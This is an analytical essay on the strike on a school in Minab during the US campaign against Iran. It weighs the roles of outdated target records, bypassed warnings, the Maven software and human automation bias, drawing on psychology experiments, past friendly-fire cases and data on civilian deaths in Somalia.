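According to EconoTimes's account of the Bloomberg investigation, Maven recommended the site, but this does not settle AI's role either. "Recommended" could mean that the software found a possible target in new data, or that it moved an entry analysts had made years earlier up a list. The second seems more likely for a building on a known naval compound. In that case, the software would have sorted existing targets and relied on the label being correct, as its users did.

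Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. According to Erfan, the officials Bloomberg cites connect this expectation with time pressure, because Maven had cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. The software would have made the school safer if staff had used the saved hours to check old records, but the pace of the opening assault reportedly left them far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts.

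This reliance could have caused the deaths only if somebody skipped a check they would otherwise have made. No published account identifies such a person or check. It is also unclear how many staff shared the expectation, and whether any of them handled the school's file.

The July and September accounts don't fit together well on this point. If MIDB and MARS already displayed warnings about old data, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to provide one. Perhaps commanders dismissed the warnings while approving the list, and people later in the process saw only a target that looked approved and current. Or Maven may have imported the records without their warnings. That would be a fault in how the systems were connected, and the software would deserve more blame than any current account gives it. But nobody has reported that this happened, and Palantir denies any fault.

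### Would one sound link have been enough?

The usual test of a cause is to ask what would have happened without it. The table applies that test to each link, keeping everything else as the sources describe it. The answers in the last column are judgments, not findings of the investigation.

| Link | Evidence that it failed | Would the school have been spared if this link alone had held? |
|---|---|---|
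| Someone recodes the building after it separates from the base | Strong on the site's change; the wrong label comes from unnamed sources in several newsrooms | Very probably. The building would have left the target list and could have joined the no-strike list |
| The 2019 note reaches the targeting database | Unnamed sources | Probably, if the note identified a school. Less surely if it only recorded a wall |
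| MARS replaces MIDB on schedule | Delay publicly acknowledged in 2024; its effect on Minab unknown | Doubtful. Someone would still have had to correct the entry |
| Analysts have time to update fixed sites | CNN's unnamed sources | Probably, because recent images showed a schoolyard in use |
| Commanders act on the warnings about old data | CNN's unnamed sources | Probably, if they held the target back until someone had rechecked it |
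| Reviewers compare old and new images before the strike | Unknown whether they tried | Probably, if they examined this building and not just the base |
| Maven flags the record as stale | Bloomberg's unnamed officials | Uncertain. Commanders had reportedly bypassed similar warnings |

Most of the links pass the test, so most can fairly be called causes. This is normal in accidents with several layers of protection, where every layer has to fail before anyone is hurt. Blame for one link therefore does not excuse the others. A US official told Cohen, without giving details, that the failures went back years and involved multiple layers of possible missteps, which fits the pattern in the table.

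The links are not equally dependable, however. A corrected code would have protected the school without anyone having to remember it on the day. A warning from Maven would have worked only if a tired officer with a thousand targets had stopped to read it and the officers above had agreed to wait. If CNN's sources are right that commanders had already bypassed warnings from two databases, they might well have bypassed a third general warning too. A specific warning, such as a picture of a football pitch beside the aimpoint, would have been much harder to ignore than a note that the record was eleven years old, which is easy to dismiss on a list full of old records.

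Speed is hard to place in the table because it affected several links at once. Defense One (2026) argued in March that the strike indicates that Maven lets targeting run faster than people can validate its steps. Without Maven, Central Command would probably have struck fewer targets on the first day, and a low-priority building might have waited long enough for an analyst to reach its record. But the United States had decades of plans for a war with Iran, and without Maven, commanders in a hurry could have struck the targets on the old list with even less review. The available evidence cannot show which would have happened, so the argument about speed is plausible but untested.

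### Human error, bad institutions or overreliance

Semafor's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Their explanation of where the error began has held up well. Semafor also said that analysts might have seen the school but failed to add it to the database, which is close to what later reports described. A similar mistake happened without AI in 1999, when the CIA misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency and passed the wrong information to the US military. The strike killed three people. According to the Times, military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. They took the lack of a warning from the agency as a sign that the target was correct, much as some staff in 2026 reportedly did when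 Maven showed no warning.

Semafor's further claim that AI would be unlikely to make such an error is weaker. Image-comparison software might have detected the wall, but according to Semafor it ran only after a human reviewer had spotted an anomaly, so it would not have run if the reviewer saw nothing wrong. Software that draws on the database label would repeat any error in it. Semafor's account of how the compound got onto the list also relies partly on how the military normally chooses fixed targets, and it was published in March, before investigators submitted their first report.

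Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), by a serving US Army officer who works with AI, makes a similar argument but concedes more. It names flawed intelligence and the fog of war as the more likely causes, but warns that a machine's recommendations can seem certain, so that reviewers confirm its logic instead of challenging it. Both points are compatible with AI having contributed to the strike, but the article does not count that kind of contribution as AI being "the source of failure".

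In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) argues that the Pentagon used a deeply flawed process for choosing targets, and that blaming the technology would be a mistake even if investigators confirmed that AI had played a role. She writes that bad data probably led to the strike, and that AI spreads the results of bad data faster and on a larger scale, with added overconfidence. But misidentification was common before these tools. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents which found that it caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. An institution that wanted to avoid such errors would design its process around the known weaknesses of both people and software, and would keep the staff whose job is to prevent civilian harm, most of whom the Pentagon had cut.

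Reporting since Crootof wrote in April has strengthened this case by revealing more organisational failures: the note that had no effect, the late database and the bypassed warnings. Still, the argument is mainly about whom to hold responsible and what to repair. No discovery about Maven could refute it, because the Pentagon also decided to buy Maven, connect it to old data and use it without settled training. The argument is therefore a sound guide to responsibility, but it does little to explain how the failure happened. To repair its process, an organisation still has to learn whether the software hid a warning or staff misunderstood what the software could do.

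The officials cited by Bloomberg described overreliance as one cause among several, which is compatible with nearly all of Crootof's argument and most of Semafor's. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on reducing civilian harm, connects these views. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that simply copies current military tasks "can speed up that type of error", Lewis told O'Connor.

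Much of the public dispute is therefore over what "caused by AI" means. It can mean that AI produced the false information, that it proposed the site as a target, that people trusted it to catch the error, or that it made the pace possible. The choice of meaning can change the verdict, as it does in accounts of the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. O'Connor writes that there was no AI to speak of at the time and that investigations blamed human error. Crootof counts automation bias as a primary cause, because the ship's combat system had marked the airliner with a fighter icon and the crew believed it despite contrary data. Both accept that a crew under stress made a terrible decision, but only Crootof names the machine's role as a cause. The AI Incident Database's *General public of Iran* page lists the Minab strike under a title in which an AI system was "reportedly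 implicated", which could have any of the four meanings.

Officials have given differing accounts of whether AI contributed to the error. In March, officials told the Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, and that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology. In September, officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed. Like Semafor's sources, the March officials may have been ruling out only a malfunction. Investigators may also have changed their minds after interviewing the people involved, so the later account deserves somewhat more weight.

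On present evidence, AI was probably a secondary cause. The outdated record came first and was enough to put the school in danger, and the reported decision to bypass the warnings removed a check that did not depend on Maven. The strongest criticism of the software is that its users expected it to provide a safeguard that did not exist. How much that expectation mattered depends on what they would have done without it, which only they and the investigators who interviewed them can say.

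## Why do human reviewers miss errors that a machine passes on?

Reviewers miss these errors largely because having a machine changes what they check. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1990s, first with students and pilots in flight simulators and more recently with army cadets. In the early experiments, people with an automated aid did better overall than people without one, but worse in the cases where the aid failed. None of these experiments reproduces the conditions a targeting staff faces on the first day of a war, but they suggest that people who approve hundreds of targets a day may miss the machine's errors, and that a second signature may add little.

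### Missing what the machine does not flag

In *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students at simulated flight controls. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, watched a map for points where they had to press a button, and watched gauges that sometimes drifted into a red zone. Half of the students also had an automated aid that was meant to announce each event and recommend a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

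On the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups faced the same events, so general carelessness can't explain the difference. Students with the aid had partly stopped watching the gauges, while the others kept watching. The aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. A manager who looked only at these totals would conclude that the aid had made the work safer and miss the new type of error it had introduced.

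The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it. On average they guessed that it announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. The common practice of warning users that an AI system can make mistakes and then leaving the checking to them may therefore fail, because people can accept the warning and still not look at the gauge.

The Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence may likewise have taken the lack of warnings to mean that nothing needed checking.

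### Accepting a wrong recommendation

Skitka's students also followed bad instructions. When the aid told them to do something that the accurate gauges or map on the same screen contradicted, they obeyed in 3.92 of six cases on average, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six times.

A reviewer may miss an error by not looking at the other evidence, by looking and deciding that the machine knows better, or by looking straight at the evidence without taking it in. More time would help in the first case but not necessarily in the other two. Investigators will also find it hard to establish afterwards which of these happened. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that some later "remembered" cues that had not been there. Targeting staff may therefore honestly describe checks that they never made.

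Anchoring, the tendency of a first answer to pull later judgments towards it, probably makes the problem worse. A target folder reaches its reviewer with a label already attached, such as "barracks", so the reviewer is more likely to check whether anything contradicts the label than to work out what the building is. An ambiguous photograph can easily seem consistent with the label. For instance, a reviewer who already assumes the building is a barracks can take a playing field as part of it.

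The newer experiments use a military task, but they reverse this order. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by visible features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more pictures. They had 10 seconds for each, or 7 seconds and a more obscured image in the harder rounds. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

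Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. How often they did so on an AI's advice depended on their background in AI. The predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most, so a little knowledge seems to make people more deferential than none. The rate was about three and a half percentage points higher in the harder rounds, which gave participants less time and a worse picture, but the design cannot separate those two effects.

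These figures measure deference rather than error, because they also count people who dropped a wrong answer for a right one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin separated the two in a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to expose bad advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

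This is the most encouraging result in the literature for anyone who relies on officers to catch a machine's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets may have done better because of their military education and training in AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets were also volunteers from a selective academy, and the civilians had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used a chatbot.

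The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested, although the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues count this as good judgment, and it is generally sensible to trust a tested system more. But officers who rely on assurances about testing could make more errors if their headquarters oversells its software.

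### Distrusting a machine that is right

Psychologists call the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed, algorithm aversion. In the nine-country experiment, people with the least background in AI were somewhat less willing to take its advice than people with a little more. Participants who had done well in practice also kept their own answers more often. Of those with a perfect practice score, 18 percent changed their answer on AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent of those who got every practice round wrong.

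Kahn and colleagues report a much larger effect. By their count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of all the trials analysed and civilians in 45.1 percent, so military training appeared to make no difference. These figures probably overstate the distrust. The paper describes an analysis limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis seems to cover nearly all the trials, including those in which a cadet had answered correctly and the AI agreed. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, which would produce about 524 trials, and the analysis includes 516. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice. The same counting method would dilute the rates for wrong advice, so those rates are safer for comparing the two groups than for measuring how often either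 goes wrong.

Still, aversion is a danger in targeting. If CNN's sources are right that commanders bypassed database warnings about old intelligence, they disregarded correct warnings, though they may have been in a hurry rather than distrustful. But a staff that sees hundreds of warnings about harmless records will learn to ignore warnings, and the same people may still accept the system's recommendations without question. A headquarters can therefore trust its software too much in one respect and too little in another, so it makes little sense to ask which it does in general.

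### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Two older cases show these mistakes in war. In both, a crew had to judge the output of a complex automated system within minutes, though neither involved modern AI.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Between those incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot then destroyed the battery with a missile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) counts two friendly-fire incidents in 11 engagements. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) counts three in 12 because it includes the F-16. By either count, about a fifth of the system's engagements involved friendly aircraft.

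Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, had warned in 1992 that the Army was heading for trouble. After the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army shortened operators' training and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers. Crews practised fixed drills and learned to trust the system without question. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the incidents, the Patriot was in a mode that required human approval, and an operator approved an attack on a misidentified aircraft. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require a person to decide.

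The loss of the F/A-18 is more instructive because commanders had already added a safeguard. After the Tornado incident, they kept launchers on standby so that someone could check before a battery fired. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and one fired. The safeguard depended on the officer knowing which mode the batteries were in, and the officer either did not know or forgot under pressure.

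Hawley also describes two slower problems. People are poor at watching a system that nearly always works. The general who asked for a review of the incidents described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". People also lose skills they no longer use, and then have to take over in the unusual cases that demand the most skill. Targeting staff don't sit at a radar waiting for missiles, so the problem of boredom may apply to them only in part. The loss of skill is a more plausible worry. An analyst who has only approved finished target folders has probably had less chance to learn the many ways a record can be wrong than one who has built folders by hand.

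Ding objects that such explanations put too much weight on operators. The Patriot had already had trouble telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones in training exercises, and nobody had fixed the problem. Ding attributes this to the way the Pentagon bought the software, in which soldiers tested it only after changes had become expensive. The Army's own review began as a study of operators' vigilance and ended with a warning against blaming them too much. Both accounts can be right about the causes, but they lead to different fixes, because more alert crews would not have corrected a faulty identification system.

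Accounts differ on whether automation bias led the USS *Vincennes* to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Crootof sees it as a case of automation bias, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the ship's Aegis combat system worked correctly and that a crew under extreme stress failed to accept the information it provided. Ding makes the narrower claim that the official investigation found Aegis supplied accurate altitude data showing the aircraft climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending.

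One explanation is that the display did not show whether an aircraft was rising or falling. Operators had to compare altitude readings in their heads or on paper, with only about four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. An engineer who had worked on the system in the 1970s had argued unsuccessfully for adding an indicator. Another possibility, from a later reconstruction, is that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. If so, how much the crew generally trusted the system had little to do with that part of the error. The *Vincennes* case is therefore weak evidence that people distrust machines, and better evidence that correct data can fail to reach the person who needs it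 in a usable form.

### From simulators to a targeting staff

Participants in the experiments probably performed worse than a professional targeting staff would. Most were students or members of the public, doing an unfamiliar task for little reward, with nobody's life at stake. A targeting staff has lawyers, written procedures and colleagues who can object. But professional experience does not remove the problem, since Skitka refers to a companion study at NASA in which trained pilots flying in two-person crews also showed automation bias.

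Other features of the experiments made errors easier to catch than they would be in targeting. Skitka's students could detect a bad instruction by glancing at a gauge they knew was accurate. The cadets had a picture and a guide to the features that mattered, and they committed to an answer before seeing any advice, which should have protected them against anchoring. An analyst with an outdated record has none of these advantages. The analyst sees the label first, and the evidence against it may be in another system and could take an hour to find. People who fail to check a gauge in front of them are probably no better at looking for evidence they do not know exists.

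The cadet experiment also had a much higher error rate than a useful targeting system would have. The researchers made about half of the advice wrong, so participants had frequent reasons to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving the software would then reduce the number of errors that reach a reviewer but make each remaining error harder to catch. An organisation therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors as the system improves.

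The cadet study also could not measure whether people would have noticed a problem that nobody had raised, which is the type of error that matters most for stale records. It tested only whether they followed wrong advice. People who are good at rejecting bad suggestions may still miss omissions, because they have no visible suggestion to doubt and nothing prompts them to search.

Nearly all of these experiments leave out pressure from the organisation. As Kahn and colleagues point out, standing procedures can require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such a procedure can approve a bad target without any personal bias that a psychological test would detect.

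### A thousand targets in a day

The campaign against Iran put reviewers under a kind of pressure that no laboratory has simulated. A serving Air Force officer, writing in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* in November 2026, puts the number of targets at more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The average was about 340 a day, so the first day was roughly three times as busy as the average.

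The 13,629 munitions that Admiral Cooper reported to the Senate amount to barely more than one per target, although planners often assign several to a single building. Some of the "targets" may therefore be individual aimpoints, in which case staff had fewer separate places to review than the total number of targets suggests. Press reports also often refer to 13,000 "strikes", which could mean something else.

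Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that the 18th Airborne Corps reached its well-known ratio, 20 people doing the work of 2,000, in 2022, two years after a first trial that had not gone especially well. The ratio compares staffing and output, but it does not show how many mistakes either group made, or how many of the 2,000 people spent their time catching other people's errors. The corps was also working mainly with artillery and missiles, and *Beyond Targeting* describes planning air attacks as significantly more complex. Central Command may therefore not have been able to make the same hundredfold reduction in staff.

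Such a reduction in staff could leave little time to review each target. As a hypothetical example that does not describe the actual staff, suppose 20 people each work one 12-hour shift and must review 1,000 targets. Together they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 person-minutes per target. If two people have to read every file, each gets 7.2 minutes per file, with no allowance for meals, briefings or discussion. With 2,000 people on the same shifts, there would be 24 person-hours per target.

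A reviewer with fourteen minutes can recognise a playground in seconds if somebody has already put a recent photograph on the screen. But fourteen minutes is very little time to find that photograph, notice that it contradicts the record, and ask another agency which is right. Staff can also review planned targets long before a war, so the time on the day is only part of the total. The fourteen minutes matter most if staff have postponed the earlier checks and are counting on the final review to catch what those would have found.

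The expected number of wrongful strikes is then

N × p × (1 − c)

where N is the number of targets, p the share of entries that are wrong in a way that would make the strike a mistake, and c the share of those bad entries that reviewers catch. With 1,000 targets and p at 1 percent, the list contains ten bad entries. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of them let one through on average. If haste reduces the share they catch to 50 percent, five get through. The table varies the assumptions. All the values are invented for illustration.

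| Situation | Targets (N) | Bad entries (p) | Caught (c) | Expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 1,000 | 1% | 90% | 1 |
| Hurried review | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 5 |
| Hurried review, half as many bad entries | 1,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Hurried review, one-fifth as many bad entries | 1,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 1 |
| Careful review, whole campaign | 13,000 | 1% | 90% | 13 |
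| Hurried review, whole campaign | 13,000 | 1% | 50% | 65 |

When the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 90 to 50 percent, the share they miss rises from 10 to 50 percent, which means five times as many wrongful strikes. To offset this, the records would have to contain one-fifth as many errors. Even if software halved the number of bad entries, the hurried staff would still make two and a half times as many wrongful strikes as the careful one.

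If errors are independent, even the careful staff, with one expected wrongful strike, has about a 63 percent chance of at least one. With five expected, the chance is above 99 percent. A commander who approves a list of this size should therefore expect some mistakes, even if every individual target looks sound.

The formula can also be used to estimate the share of errors that reviewers caught. In May, Minab was the only case of civilian harm that Central Command was investigating. If it were the only wrongful strike among 13,000 targets, and 1 percent of the entries had been bad, reviewers would have caught more than 99 percent of the bad entries. That would be extraordinary for people working at this speed. Perhaps far fewer than 1 percent of the entries were bad, or perhaps the count of wrongful strikes is incomplete, because a wrongly chosen target may be empty when the missile arrives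 and a command may not learn of deaths it does not investigate.

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In the formula, approval alone changes neither N nor p. It prevents harm only through c, and requiring a person to sign does not determine how many errors that person will find.

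### Two reviewers and one database

Having more people review each target helps less when they all read the same database, because their mistakes are related. If two reviewers each missed half of the bad entries and their misses were unrelated, together they should miss only a quarter, and the five wrongful strikes in the example above would fall to 2.5.

Suppose again that ten of the 1,000 entries are wrong. For eight of them, everything in the database agrees with the false label, so no reviewer can find the error there. The other two contain visible contradictions, and each reviewer notices 90 percent of these. One reviewer then misses 8.2 of the ten errors on average. A second reviewer, working separately from the same records, reduces this to 8.02, and a third to about 8.002. A manager who knew only that one reviewer misses 82 percent of errors, and assumed that a second reviewer's misses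 were independent of the first's, would expect the pair to miss 6.7.

Checking a different source of information catches far more errors than having another person read the same one. If the second reviewer ignored the database and caught half of all the errors by looking at a recent photograph of each site, the number missed would fall from 8.2 to 4.1. This reviewer could be much more useful than the first, even if less careful.

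The same reasoning applies to the later steps of approval. A lawyer may be excellent at judging whether US forces can lawfully attack a barracks, and a commander at judging whether the attack is worth a missile. But if the folder describes a barracks, neither can tell from it that the building is a school. Their signatures show that several qualified people agreed on what to do if the record was right. A language model that summarises the folder can't detect the error either, however accurate its summary.

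Sharing the work can also reduce each person's effort. Skitka tested this in a second experiment, in which 144 students flew the same simulated flights, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. Both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring the instruments, although the co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to solve. The instruments were always accurate, so the pairs did not share a bad source, but the second person still made no measurable difference. Across all the crews, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions.

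One likely reason is that people relax when they share responsibility with someone or something else. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both types. Making people formally accountable does not reliably reverse this. Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, so perhaps conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more.

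Skitka's second experiment also tested several simpler remedies. Some students were told to verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" next to each one. Neither measure reduced errors. Students who were taught about automation bias followed wrong instructions 2.59 times out of six on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. None of the measures, including adding a second crew member, reduced the number of events that students missed because the aid had not announced them.

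## Does AI-assisted targeting kill more civilians or fewer?

Nobody has published data that could settle whether AI-assisted targeting kills more civilians or fewer. Supporters of AI in targeting can describe ways it might spare civilians, but they cannot point to a campaign in which it demonstrably did. The best available comparison, from Somalia, shows more civilian deaths after Maven arrived than before. But the US government loosened its strike rules in the same year, and US forces were striking far more often.

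Part of the dispute arises because the two sides measure different things. The number of civilians killed in a campaign is

S × d

where S is the number of strikes and d is the average number of civilians each one kills. Supporters mostly argue that AI lowers d, and critics mostly argue that it raises S. Both can be right. If software lets a force strike twice as often, d has to fall by more than half before fewer civilians die. Supporters can reply that faster strikes may shorten a war, in which case the total for the whole war matters most, but that is even harder to compare.

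### How AI might spare civilians

The simplest argument that AI could reduce civilian deaths is that people miss things. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, favours using AI to help select targets. He recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that US forces collected far more information than their analysts could process. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose 2026 book *Project Maven* is the main source on the programme's early years, describes five people watching drone footage all day and still missing a lot (Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). Software could search the footage nobody watched and might find civilians, such as a family in a courtyard.

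Another argument is that software can check proposed targets against records of protected sites. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a tool that Palantir engineers demonstrated in June 2025. It searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The search always includes the no-strike list, and the user chooses the radius, the other data sources and how many times to run the check. Because the no-strike list can be out of date, Palantir suggests adding phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid groups. A separate, optional AI tool scans such material for signs of civilians, and a user confirms or rejects what it finds.

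This is the most convincing part of the case because it offers a specific remedy for a known weakness. However, much depends on which sources the tool searches. It might find a school missing from the no-strike list if it also searched local websites, but not if it searched the list alone. It is not public whether Central Command used this tool in the Iran campaign, or with which sources.

After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a Maven team member wrote that the victims would have lived if the project had not been delayed, Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. Another, who had seen US forces kill their own side by mistake, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Neither claim is based on a test. A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven objected that people always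 say it will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus considers that objection easy to dispute if taken literally, because software can spot civilians whom people miss, but finds the net effect on civilian deaths unclear.

The retired Air Force general David Deptula, another supporter, unintentionally shows why the benefit may not reach civilians. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 it could take more than 45 days to get a target in Syria approved, because the rules for some targets demanded certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Better checks could give commanders that assurance sooner, and they could use the time saved for a closer look at each target or for more targets. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, also thinks AI could help but sees a tension between its speed and a thorough assessment of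 who is nearby.

Deptula also doubts that these tools would be useful in a war with China, where planners might face thousands of targets a day. The campaign against Iran, with more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, was closer to such a war than to the hunt for individual militants, in which planners could wait weeks.

### How accurate is Maven's image recognition?

The best-known accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024: about 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, according to Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, published in Air Force Times and Military Times. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, attributes the uneven performance partly to training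 data that emphasised deserts.

Earlier figures for Maven's accuracy vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report of about 80 percent accuracy a week into the first combat trials. Kraus, drawing on Manson, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. Manson also reports that the first models were less than 30 percent accurate in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Differences in terrain may explain much of this variation, but the figures may also measure different things, because "accuracy" can mean the share of real objects that the software finds or the share of its detections that are right.

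Software can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 100 vehicles on a road is military, and that the software flags 90 percent of the military vehicles and, by mistake, 5 percent of the civilian ones. Among 10,000 vehicles, it flags 90 military and 495 civilian vehicles, so only about 15 percent of its alerts are right. If the same software were scanning a column of enemy tanks, nearly all its alerts would be right. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to the danger to civilians unless it is reported with the mix of objects in the test.

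Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, goes too far in the other direction. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf argues that targeting with a reliability of 30 to 60 percent is not really different from indiscriminate targeting. That would follow if forces fired at whatever the software flagged, but people review the detections, so the harm to civilians also depends on how many wrong ones they let through. Comparing the software with analysts is also of limited use, because the choice in practice is usually between people with the software and people without it. Even a mediocre detector can help if nobody would otherwise have watched the footage. The figures do show that the software can be worse than a human, at least at this task in 2024.

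No newer accuracy rate is public. The models have probably improved, since image recognition in general has, and Maven's developers can retrain them. Manson says that in early 2022 the software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and that engineers retrained it overnight on pictures of Russian armour. The quick retraining is encouraging, but the software may perform worst when a war starts somewhere new.

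Officials have released figures on speed rather than accuracy. In May 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image recognition. In a speech that month, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025), he said nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. He then measured progress by "how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models process an image, and said the delay had fallen by 80 percent in a year. He also announced that the agency had accredited two models under a new reliability standard, one of them used in Maven. The agency may well hold good accuracy data, but outsiders cannot learn from the accreditation how often a model mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one.

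### The vehicle at Barisha

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home from work at an olive press. Shabibi (2026) describes what followed in *Maven's dawn*, a study for the civilian harm monitor Airwars that draws on Manson's book and interviews by the US broadcaster NPR. Most US surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, a father of five, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

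The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review, but it never released the results.

If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. The detection didn't show who was inside or why they were driving there, so the commander had to judge that in the middle of a raid. Better awareness of objects therefore led to an attack that might not have happened otherwise. The argument that AI spares civilians by noticing more assumes that whoever receives the alert can tell a civilian from a threat and has time to do so. If they can't, more detections create more opportunities for wrong decisions.

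One disputed case cannot show how often this happens. An observer might have spotted the vehicle a minute later, and the commander might have attacked anyway. There must also be cases in which an extra detection stopped a strike, but these rarely become public because nobody dies. Kraus describes an early raid in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Such a detection could save or cost a life, depending on who the person is and how the soldiers respond.

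### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's study is also the only public attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven arrived. The US news site The Intercept published it on 18 November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. The study compares Airwars' records for the two years up to that month with those for the two years after it. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from those counts.

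| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | up by about a third |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | up by roughly half |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the higher number of strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Deaths per strike would have had to fall by nearly 60 percent to keep the total at 25.

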